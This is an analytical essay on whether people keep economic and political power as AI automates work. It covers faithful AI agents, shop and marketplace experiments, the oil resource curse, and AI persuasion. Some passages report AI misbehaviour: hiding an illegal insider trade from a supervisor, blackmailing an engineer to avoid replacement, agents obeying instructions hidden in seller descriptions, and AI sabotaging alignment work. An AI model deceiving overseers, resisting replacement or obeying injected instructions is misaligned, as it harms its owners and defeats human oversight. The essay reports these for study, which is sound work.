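The most important assumption Catalini and colleagues make is that AI systems are bad at checking other AI systems. Such checking is cheap, and if it worked it would remove the bottleneck of human checking. They assume that a checker trained like the system it checks will miss the same mistakes, so they multiply the drift by a large penalty. This is reasonable for two copies of one model, but less obviously so for systems that different companies have built in different ways, or for work that is easy to check, such as a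 mathematical proof. Catalini and colleagues propose tools that summarise an AI system's behaviour for human experts, simulated practice for trainees, and systems that become cautious when nobody can supervise them.

### If AI agents serve their owners faithfully

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital, which very capable AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

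Davidson sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to keep capital for themselves. An owner who wants to compete as hard as possible can tell her agents to make as much money as they can, and she still owns the result even if she never looks at what they are doing. He does not consider handing decisions to AI a loss of control in itself, because a faithful agent that knows more than its owner could get her more of what she wants, as a good doctor does for a patient who knows no medicine.

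Such agents could also warn people. Davidson questions whether the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies could gradually lose their power if each had an honest adviser far more intelligent than any human. The adviser would tell them what was about to happen and could help them agree to stop. Cooperation would be easier because these leaders are few and deal with each other repeatedly. The danger would also develop slowly enough for people to study it as it grew.

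Christiano had set out a more general version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. People with equally capable AI that is faithful to them could copy any plan that would make the 1% grow, and apply it to each 1% of the world's resources they control. They could build up wealth and security first and decide later what to use the resources for. If both sides earn 30% and reinvest all of it, people still control 99% however large the economy becomes.

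The argument holds even if faithful agents earn considerably less because they spend money on checks or refuse harmful deals. If they earned only 25% a year, the other systems would need about 92 years to catch up with people. By then the economy would have to be almost 20 billion times its original size, and growth would hit physical limits long before that. A small group of openly hostile AI investors is therefore much less dangerous to people than unfaithful agents managing their own 99% would be.

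The reply therefore depends on agents being faithful even where nobody can check them. An owner who never looks at what her agents do would keep her share only if they never diverted anything, and in the diversion example they do. Owners would also have to want honest advice and act on it, and they would need agents about as good as their rivals' agents. Christiano himself listed many ways copying could fail. People are easier to kill than software and may be easier to manipulate, and an AI system that doesn't care about human survival can take risks that people can't.

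Davidson thinks half-faithful AI would not last. People would set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more faithful, and these systems would either be faithful enough to make progress, which would improve their successors, or unfaithful enough to sabotage the work. Sabotage would be an ordinary attempt by AI to gain power, which he regards as a separate and more worrying danger. He concedes that AI might neither help much nor sabotage anything, but he thinks people would probably notice.

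He then tries to make the best case against his own view. In it, about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Buyers prefer agents that flatter them and play down distant risks. A minority still wants the truth, but it is less keen to deploy AI or start AI companies, so it owns less of the economy each year. He finds this more convincing than he expected, but still guesses that scenarios in which all people lose power despite faithful AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

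The number is a guess, but the argument behind it is strong. Competition alone gives an AI system no reason to work against its owner, so Christiano's and Critch's scenarios require unfaithful AI or owners who don't want to know what their AI is doing. Davidson's reply applies only to owners, though, and he agrees that wealth would become very concentrated.

### AI agents as shopkeepers, buyers and sellers

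In 2025, researchers began testing how well AI agents manage other people's money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's model Claude, named Claudius, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claudius was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, and talk to customers. It found suppliers well enough, but staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop.

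For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including one that always showed what Claudius had paid for its stock. Few weeks then ended in a loss. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also tested whether one AI can supervise another by adding an AI chief executive to oversee Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The shop may have become profitable in spite of this supervision. Both agents ran on the same model and, as Catalini and colleagues would expect, shared many blind spots. Neither objected to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in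 advance, until a member of staff pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

In another incident, during a vote on a name for the shop's chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted the same way. Claudius then announced that a member of staff called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control of the shop. They could do so easily because the shop was small and had a few human overseers. They had also never let Claudius make payments without asking a person.

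*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated markets in which AI agents deal with each other rather than with people. The agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want certain Mexican dishes at a restaurant with live music. A suitable meal was worth twice the average price of the dishes to her, and any other meal was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $10 on average, she gained $11 from a suitable meal at $9 and lost $9 on an unsuitable one at the same price.

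The strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool showed each agent the three businesses that best fitted its request. They did worse with an ordinary search. When the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

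The buyers' agents also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest advantage in their results was 4.5-fold. Taking the first of several equally good offers does the customer no harm. But if buyers' agents behave like this, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food. A firm that waits for a person to approve each offer will lose most of its orders, so delegation by buyers would force sellers to delegate too.

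Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat by inventing awards, giving false warnings about competitors, or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the business that had hidden them. To serve its owner faithfully, an agent must therefore also resist manipulation by the people it deals with.

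An owner may not be able to tell whether her agent chose well. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store where researchers can change the products and the page and see what an AI shopper picks. They compare each product's share of sales across AI models, but do not mark any choice as correct. If two agents with the same instructions buy different things, the model behind the agent partly determines what the economy sells.

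The tests most relevant to dismissing a manager are more artificial. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2023 simulation in which GPT-4, working as a stock trader, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. In a later test, Claude Opus 4 read in company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84 to 96% of runs, depending on the conditions. The testers had deliberately left it no other way to avoid being replaced, so these percentages don't measure how often AI managers would do this in a real firm. Even so, the results mean an owner can't assume that an AI manager will accept dismissal.

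All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current systems are far more capable, so the earlier models' clumsy mistakes are weak evidence about future AI managers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) may stay relevant for longer because it studied how well people can judge their own agents. In December 2025, 69 employees took part in a week-long market for their own belongings. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent with a $100 budget traded for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

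Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, on an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices.

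People with the weaker agent, Haiku, hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. After seeing all the results side by side, 17 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

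The participants were volunteers from one AI company who were trading cheap second-hand goods for fun, and they might have checked more carefully if more money had been at stake. Owners of capital can also compare annual returns more easily than a person can compare a used bicycle with a box of books. But comparing returns would expose only an agent that does worse than the others, so it would not reveal the loss if all agents diverted the same 5%.

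## Whether governments stay responsive when they no longer need workers

Owners who suspect their AI managers of diverting money can go to court, and citizens who own nothing can vote for a share of the profits. Both remedies work only if the government takes their side. Governments have had practical reasons to do so, because people pay the taxes, do the work and fight the wars. Taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* If those taxes disappeared, the US government would have to triple its other revenue to maintain its spending.

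This dependence on ordinary workers is fairly recent. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), land was the scarce input before industrialisation, and populations grew until wages barely kept people alive. One worker more or less hardly mattered. Since industrialisation, output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold and labour has been the scarcest input, which would no longer be true under full automation.

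The need for soldiers has changed with technology before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites an ancient example from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry weapons made of it, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantries, and as armies grew, power spread and economic inequality fell. Armed robots could reverse this, since a ruler who owned enough of them would need few people's loyalty.

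### Why elites have accepted democracy

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have an influential theory of how these needs led to voting rights. They argue that elites resist democracy because it takes away their power and exposes them to whatever policies the majority wants. In this account, elites give way when those policies threaten them less or when a revolt threatens them more.

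Industry made the wealth of the rich harder to confiscate and gave ordinary people more ways to put pressure on governments. A landlord's wealth is easy to confiscate, because peasants can divide an estate into farms and the landlord can't carry it abroad. Dividing up a car factory would wreck it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gain from some of what voters ask for, such as schools that train their workers. Workers in cities can gather quickly, conscripts can refuse to fight, and a strike in one industry can stop several others.

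Suppose, to illustrate the bargain with invented numbers, that an elite earns 100. Under democracy it would pay 30 in extra tax and get back 10 from a better-educated workforce, a net cost of 20. Refusing democracy would mean spending 10 on police and facing a one-in-four chance of a revolt that costs 80, an expected total of 30, so the elite accepts democracy. Under full automation, voters without wages might demand 60, and their schooling would return nothing to the elite. If robots cut the cost of policing to 2 and the chance of revolt to 1%, refusing would have an expected cost of 2.8, compared with 60 for accepting.

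*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) suggests that democracy may belong to a short period between industrialization and automation. With automation, strikes and draft resistance would stop working as threats, and machines might suppress protests better than human police can. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because a large class living on welfare payments would probably demand more redistribution, and redistribution would do less damage to production.

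Garfinkel also makes a simpler argument from history. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only about 200 of them. Other trends have reversed after a couple of centuries, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe. He put the chance at about four in five that, if people and states still exist a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller fraction of people will live in proper democracies.

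The historical argument alone does not justify that much confidence in the figure. Christianity and Islam also spread for a few centuries and then continued for many more, and nobody has counted how often a trend that has lasted 200 years goes on to last 1,000. The economic argument is better, but it mainly explains why elites hand over power. An elite in an existing democracy would have to take power back, against resistance from courts, officials, soldiers and voters who are used to having it. The numbers above do not account for how difficult that would be.

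### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine extend the argument from democracy to everything that states and companies do for people. In their view, powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten the organizations' hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax collects more when its citizens are productive, so it builds schools and roads, runs fair courts and lets people start businesses. Companies that compete for programmers offer them free meals and laundry.

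If AI does the work, states no longer earn back what they spend on people. Their revenue would come from taxing AI companies and the companies that use AI, so they would gain more by spending on power stations than on schools. In reply to the claim that parents will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine argue that even if they do, the state would have lost its financial reason to pay for the school. A state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might also fall behind states that did not. People would then depend on charity and have little bargaining power to demand it.

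The evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on payments for a natural resource instead of taxes from their citizens. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies to that extent, Drago and Laine would regard it as a sign that the curse they warn about had begun.

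### What oil has done to governments

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was the first careful statistical test of that question, and covered 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Earlier work had concentrated on the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so researchers could not separate the effect of oil from the effects of religion or colonial history. Ross found that oil and mineral wealth both tend to make states less democratic, including outside the Middle East.

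He tested three explanations. The first is that governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend on patronage, so the public has less reason to demand a say. The second is that they can afford larger security forces. The third is that growth based on oil may not bring the social and cultural changes, such as wider education, that usually come before democracy. The first explanation has a weakness that matters for AI. John Waterbury, a scholar of the region, saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, even when heavy taxes caused revolts.

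Some early estimates of the effect were very large. Leonard Wantchekon, a political economist, calculated in 2002 that a 1% rise in dependence on exports of raw materials makes authoritarian rule nearly 8% more likely. But his study, like much of this research, compared different countries. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but the two also differ in many other ways, and Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy before oil drilling began there.

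Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 to 2006 and controlling for permanent differences between countries. They found no systematic tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. If they are right, the apparent link between oil and authoritarianism comes from other things that oil states have in common.

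Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They concede that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They explain the change by noting that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments seized control of it in the 1970s. Other researchers found the same change after statistically estimating the values missing from Haber and Menaldo's data.

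| Study | Countries and years | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | 113 states, 1971–1997 | Oil and minerals go with less democracy |
| Haber and Menaldo | Historical data, 1800–2006 | No curse once each country is compared with its own past |
| Andersen and Ross | The same historical data | Possibly no curse before the 1970s, a pronounced one since about 1980 |

The later result is the most convincing of the three because it accounts for the other two. It is also narrower than the popular version of the resource curse. Andersen and Ross find that oil money hinders transitions to democracy, which means it helps dictators stay in office. Their finding is weaker evidence that such money would bring down an existing democracy.

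### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil. It had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, and it had a capable civil service, little corruption and a critical press long before it found oil. By early 2025 the fund in which it saves its oil income was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage.

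Norway shows that good institutions can manage large oil and gas revenues, but not that they would survive if the state didn't need its people. About 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from other sources, and the country still depends on its nurses, engineers and conscripts. Fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's GDP in the mid-1990s, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Botswana may be a better test, because its mineral exports were worth 35% of GDP, the highest figure for minerals in Ross's list. It has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, though it also still needed workers and soldiers.

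Dictators also differ in how they treat people they do not need. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

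The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat bought off the population with public services, while those who didn't kept the money. Drago and Laine expect this protection to fail under AI. AI surveillance could find plotters early and armed drones could defeat those it missed, and rulers who share only out of fear can stop once the danger has passed. The oil states therefore offer little reassurance about living standards, because even if a government that doesn't need its people treats them very well, they have few ways to make it continue.

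### Where AI differs from oil

AI could be worse than oil in two ways. First, oil states still need people to staff their ministries and security forces, and AI could eventually do both jobs. Second, oil runs out or loses its market, so Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, and its rulers have begun to treat women better as they bring them into the workforce. A state that gets its income from AI would have no such reason to prepare to need its citizens again.

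Other differences make the comparison less frightening. In the standard definition, a rentier state receives its money directly from foreigners, and only a few people take part in earning it. Private companies would earn AI profits at home, and a government would have to tax them. Their shareholders would have the same reason to demand a say in government that taxpayers have always had. If Andersen and Ross are right that the curse began when governments took over the oil, private ownership of AI might prevent a government from becoming independent of everyone. The government would then depend on AI companies and their owners, who are far fewer than today's taxpayers.

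Most states that struck oil were poor and had weak institutions, while several of the countries likely to automate first are rich democracies with educated populations. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expects AI to raise social tensions in such countries, but thinks faster growth and governments' capacity to respond may offset much of the harm.

Growth also makes generosity more affordable. Korinek points out that a small fraction of the additional output could compensate every worker who loses her wages, although he expects political obstacles. Suppose workers used to earn 60 out of an output of 100. Once output reaches 1,000, the government can replace all their wages with 6% of it, and at 10,000 with 0.6%. An elite might pay that much just to avoid trouble. But if people asked for their old share of output instead of their old wages, they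 would still be asking for 60%.

### Power that does not come from work

Trammell and Patel expect the shift from labor to capital to make redistribution easier for as long as democracy lasts. Today a government that taxes high earners heavily risks discouraging work and enterprise. If machines do the work, the government no longer has to let people keep much of what they earn to motivate them. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. A legislature could therefore equalize capital income without setting a precedent for violating personal rights in general.

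These are good arguments about what a democracy could do, though taxing capital would still slow growth. It is harder to say whether democracy would last. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel reply to Garfinkel that real power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may let more and more people do enormous damage, for example by designing a virus. At present it's a crime to demand $100,000 a year from the rich in return for not releasing one, but Trammell and Patel call that a political fact, not a technological one. They hope that, with some imagination, societies can spread enough of this power to give everyone a say, but not enough to cause a global collapse. They compare this to how people started going to the gym once physical work no longer kept them fit.

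A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this argument unconvincing in a comment under the essay. The comment argues that engineered diseases kill people, so they threaten a state less as it comes to rely on machines. And if ordinary people could coerce a state, its leaders would see a large free population as a danger and try to shrink or confine it. The commenter adds that AI could replace officials, police and soldiers at about the same time as it replaces other workers.

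The commenter's argument is stronger. A threat of mass death is a poor way to settle a tax rate, because a person who carries it out usually harms her own side, and a single fanatic has as much of this power as a million moderate voters. But Trammell and Patel's broader point still holds, that people could have power because law and government institutions give it to them, even if they produce nothing. Korinek notes that current law requires politicians, judges and company officers to be human. Such rules keep people in these positions even when they are no longer the most capable candidates, but achieve little if the officeholder signs whatever an AI system recommends.

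### Whether idle owners would keep their property

People who own capital can live on their returns, but they still depend on a government that is able and willing to protect their property. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that economists who model a fully automated economy usually take property rights for granted. In practice, a person's shares or house are often an entry in a database run by a state or a company. The entry has value because the state can find out when someone ignores it, can use force against them, and is willing to act as an independent judge. Communist and colonial governments have shown how quickly an owner can lose everything when that willingness ends.

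He also warns that the risk of error compounds when an analysis relies on several such assumptions. If it relies on ten, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, and these are not. A country that keeps honest courts is also more likely to keep elections and collect taxes, but this connection also means that several protections could fail together.

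The economists answer that owners of every kind gain from secure property. An AI company that helped a government seize pensioners' shares would have reason to fear that its own property would be next. Suppose the most powerful owners hold 90% of all capital and everyone else holds 10%. Seizing the 10% would make the powerful owners about 11% richer. But if the seizure also weakened the courts enough to give each of them an extra 1% chance a year of losing everything, then after about 11 years their expected wealth would be lower than if they had seized nothing. If everyone else held only 1%, this would take about one year. By this reasoning, small owners are safer when they hold a smaller share of capital.

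Present experience supports the answer up to a point, since states protect retired people's savings even though retired people do no paid work. But pensioners vote, they have children who care about them, and most workers expect to be old one day, which gives workers a reason to protect pensioners that a machine-run firm would not have. Powerful owners would also feel safe if the government made clear that it would take property only from a group that excluded them. Colonial powers took land from conquered peoples while protecting title deeds at home, and investors at home did not panic.

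Land may be the weakest point for the same reason. People could own a tiny share of all capital by value and still hold land that expanding firms want for solar panels and factories. A government could also take their wealth without abolishing property, for example by raising taxes on homes until their owners had to sell. So secure property does protect people against casual theft, but it is a poor substitute for political rights because it depends on them.

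### How wealth and political influence feed each other

Money can change laws, which in turn affect who makes more money. If an AI company earns $100 billion a year and a proposed law would take another 10% of it, defeating the law is worth $10 billion a year to the company. Raising the chance of defeating it by just 10 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year. If the company's opponents are unions with a million members who each pay $500 a year, the unions collect $500 million a year, half of what the company could justify spending.

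After ten years of 30% growth, the company's profits are almost 14 times as large, and the same improvement in its chances is worth $13.8 billion. If the unions have meanwhile lost nine-tenths of their members to automation, they have $50 million. The ratio between the two sums has risen from 2:1 to 276:1 without anyone breaking a law or cancelling an election.

Money buys less in politics than these ratios suggest. A campaign gains little from its hundredth advertisement, large companies often lobby against each other, and voters who have lost their jobs are hard to persuade that all is well. How governments fund themselves may be a more lasting danger. Dorrell observes that a state that collected a large surplus from big technology companies and shared it out could still be democratic, but would be more likely to respond to a narrow group of corporate interests. A government that gets half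 its budget from five companies will listen to them whether or not they donate to the ruling party.

Companies can also revise their promises to share profits. OpenAI adopted a structure meant to limit its investors' profits and distribute anything above the limit to the world. By April 2025, as Drago and Laine point out, it was changing that structure to remove the limits.

For now, workers can push back because employers still need them. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers struck in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automated cranes and gates they had demanded. Each group won its terms by withholding work that nobody else could yet do. A law or constitutional guarantee passed while workers have that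 leverage could outlast it if later governments still have some reason to obey.

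## How the economy can change the preferences it serves

People use votes, purchases and strikes to show governments and firms what they want. These signals protect people less if firms can change what people want. An economy could then devote all its output to living people, meet every demand they express, and still serve them badly.

### Choice, reflection and welfare

Suppose a teacher gets into bed at eleven, opens a short-video app and watches until one. She chose two hours of video, but at breakfast she wishes she had stopped after twenty minutes, because she wants to be patient with her pupils. Stopping then is her reflective preference, meaning what she would choose after thinking it over. What is best for her welfare, meaning how well her life goes, may differ from both. If she had stopped after twenty minutes, she could have slept for six hours and forty minutes before getting up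 at six. She thinks that would be plenty, but she might be healthier and happier with eight hours.

The company behind the app earns money only from the time she chose to spend on it, not from her sleep. If advertising brings in 15 cents an hour, the company makes 30 cents from the two hours she spent on the app that evening. It would have made 5 cents if she had stopped after 20 minutes, as she wishes she had.

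Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that choices reflect impulse, addiction and social pressure as well as values. Someone who puts her career before her family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. Institutions then lose more information as each turns what people want into its own metric. A user's wish for connection becomes daily active users for the platform, ad impressions for advertisers and quarterly revenue for investors, and these figures can be the same whether she enjoyed her evening on the platform or regrets it.

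### How tastes adapt to what sellers offer

Sellers have long tried to learn what persuades buyers, but studying one person usually cost more than it earned. If knowing what persuades a particular customer is worth $2 a year, a firm won't pay an employee $20 to find out, but it will study every customer if an AI system can do it for ten cents each. The system can try many variations and repeat whatever leads to more purchases or longer viewing, without needing a theory of human nature. Customers form habits around what they get, and those habits then appear as demand in the next round of data.

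A company can change its users' preferences even when it is trying to help them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large short-video platform that wanted people to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed to a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

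Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would watch. The reminders revealed this interest, and the platform began recommending more celebrity videos. Judged by what these users chose, the platform then served them better, although the campaign was meant to encourage them to go to bed. Because their interest in celebrities probably existed before the reminders, this is weak evidence that recommendations create tastes.

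An experiment on the social network X comes closer to showing a lasting change. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

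Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it, probably because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither switch detectably changed party allegiance or wellbeing. The difference between the effects of the two switches is somewhat uncertain, because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they may be easier to influence than people who had kept the default.

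### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can adapt its arguments to each reply. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a real catalogue, a random fifth of which they had secretly marked as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which. Each participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

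| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. But the stakes were low. Only about a third of participants kept the book when offered a dollar instead, so most were choosing among things they hardly valued. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the fraction who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the versions with persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. This only partly tests reflective preference, because it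 shows that most of these people still thought the book was worth more than a dollar but doesn't show whether they would have picked it over the others without the persuasion.

Political opinions might be harder to change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human.

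AI moved opinion by about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

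The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. This is also a problem for reflective preferences, because thinking something over helps less if the facts are wrong.

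In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. Among those who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' detectably affected what they gave. A single conversation with an AI can win a sale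 or a donation, and perhaps a vote if it comes just before an election, but its lasting effect on opinions is small.

### Getting used to AI company

Companionship is a better place to look for lasting change because it involves repeated contact. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of an openly available AI model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

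In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Yet users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and after the month they were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the cold versions.

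Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. Most of these people would probably have shown the pattern regardless of how warm the AI was. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version is also used for emotional conversations instead of political ones. More generally, developers usually train models on people's reactions to single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. That method would favour a version whose appeal fades, rather than one people grow to like.

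A smaller trial is more reassuring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, with three weeks of playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results, the 183 participants showed no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial this small could easily miss a small effect, but neither trial supports the claim that AI companions harm the average user within a month. If people come to prefer AI company over longer periods, they will also spend less on relational goods, the human services that might otherwise support some wages.

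### What short experiments cannot show

Effects can grow over time as well as fade, so a four-week trial can underestimate or overestimate the long-term effect of a change. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, cites an experiment by the music service Pandora in which changing the number of advertisements could have more than twice as large an effect after a year as after two months.

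The effect of hundreds of conversations also cannot be inferred from the effect of one. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation a month about the same policy, and each leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points. A year of conversations would move her by about 23 points if the shifts add up, but by only 1.9 if each conversation just renews the effect of the last. The experiments do not show which is closer to the truth.

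Experiments also compare people within the same society. If AI companions changed what everyone expected of a friend, including people who never used them, both groups would change together and the comparison would not detect the change. Experiments would also miss changes in the tastes of children who grow up with AI tutors and companions, because these children have no earlier tastes to compare with their new ones. Most of these experiments measure what people choose, feel or believe, and few measure whether people are glad of the change.

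### Culture when people are not needed

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about culture that cannot be tested in a few weeks. They treat ideas, customs and beliefs as competing to spread from person to person. Useful ones, such as recipes or money, tended to spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could also spread, but only up to a point. A creed that forbade farming would die out as its followers starved or lost their land to neighbours who still had food and soldiers. Culture therefore had to keep enough people alive and productive, though its customs could still be cruel.

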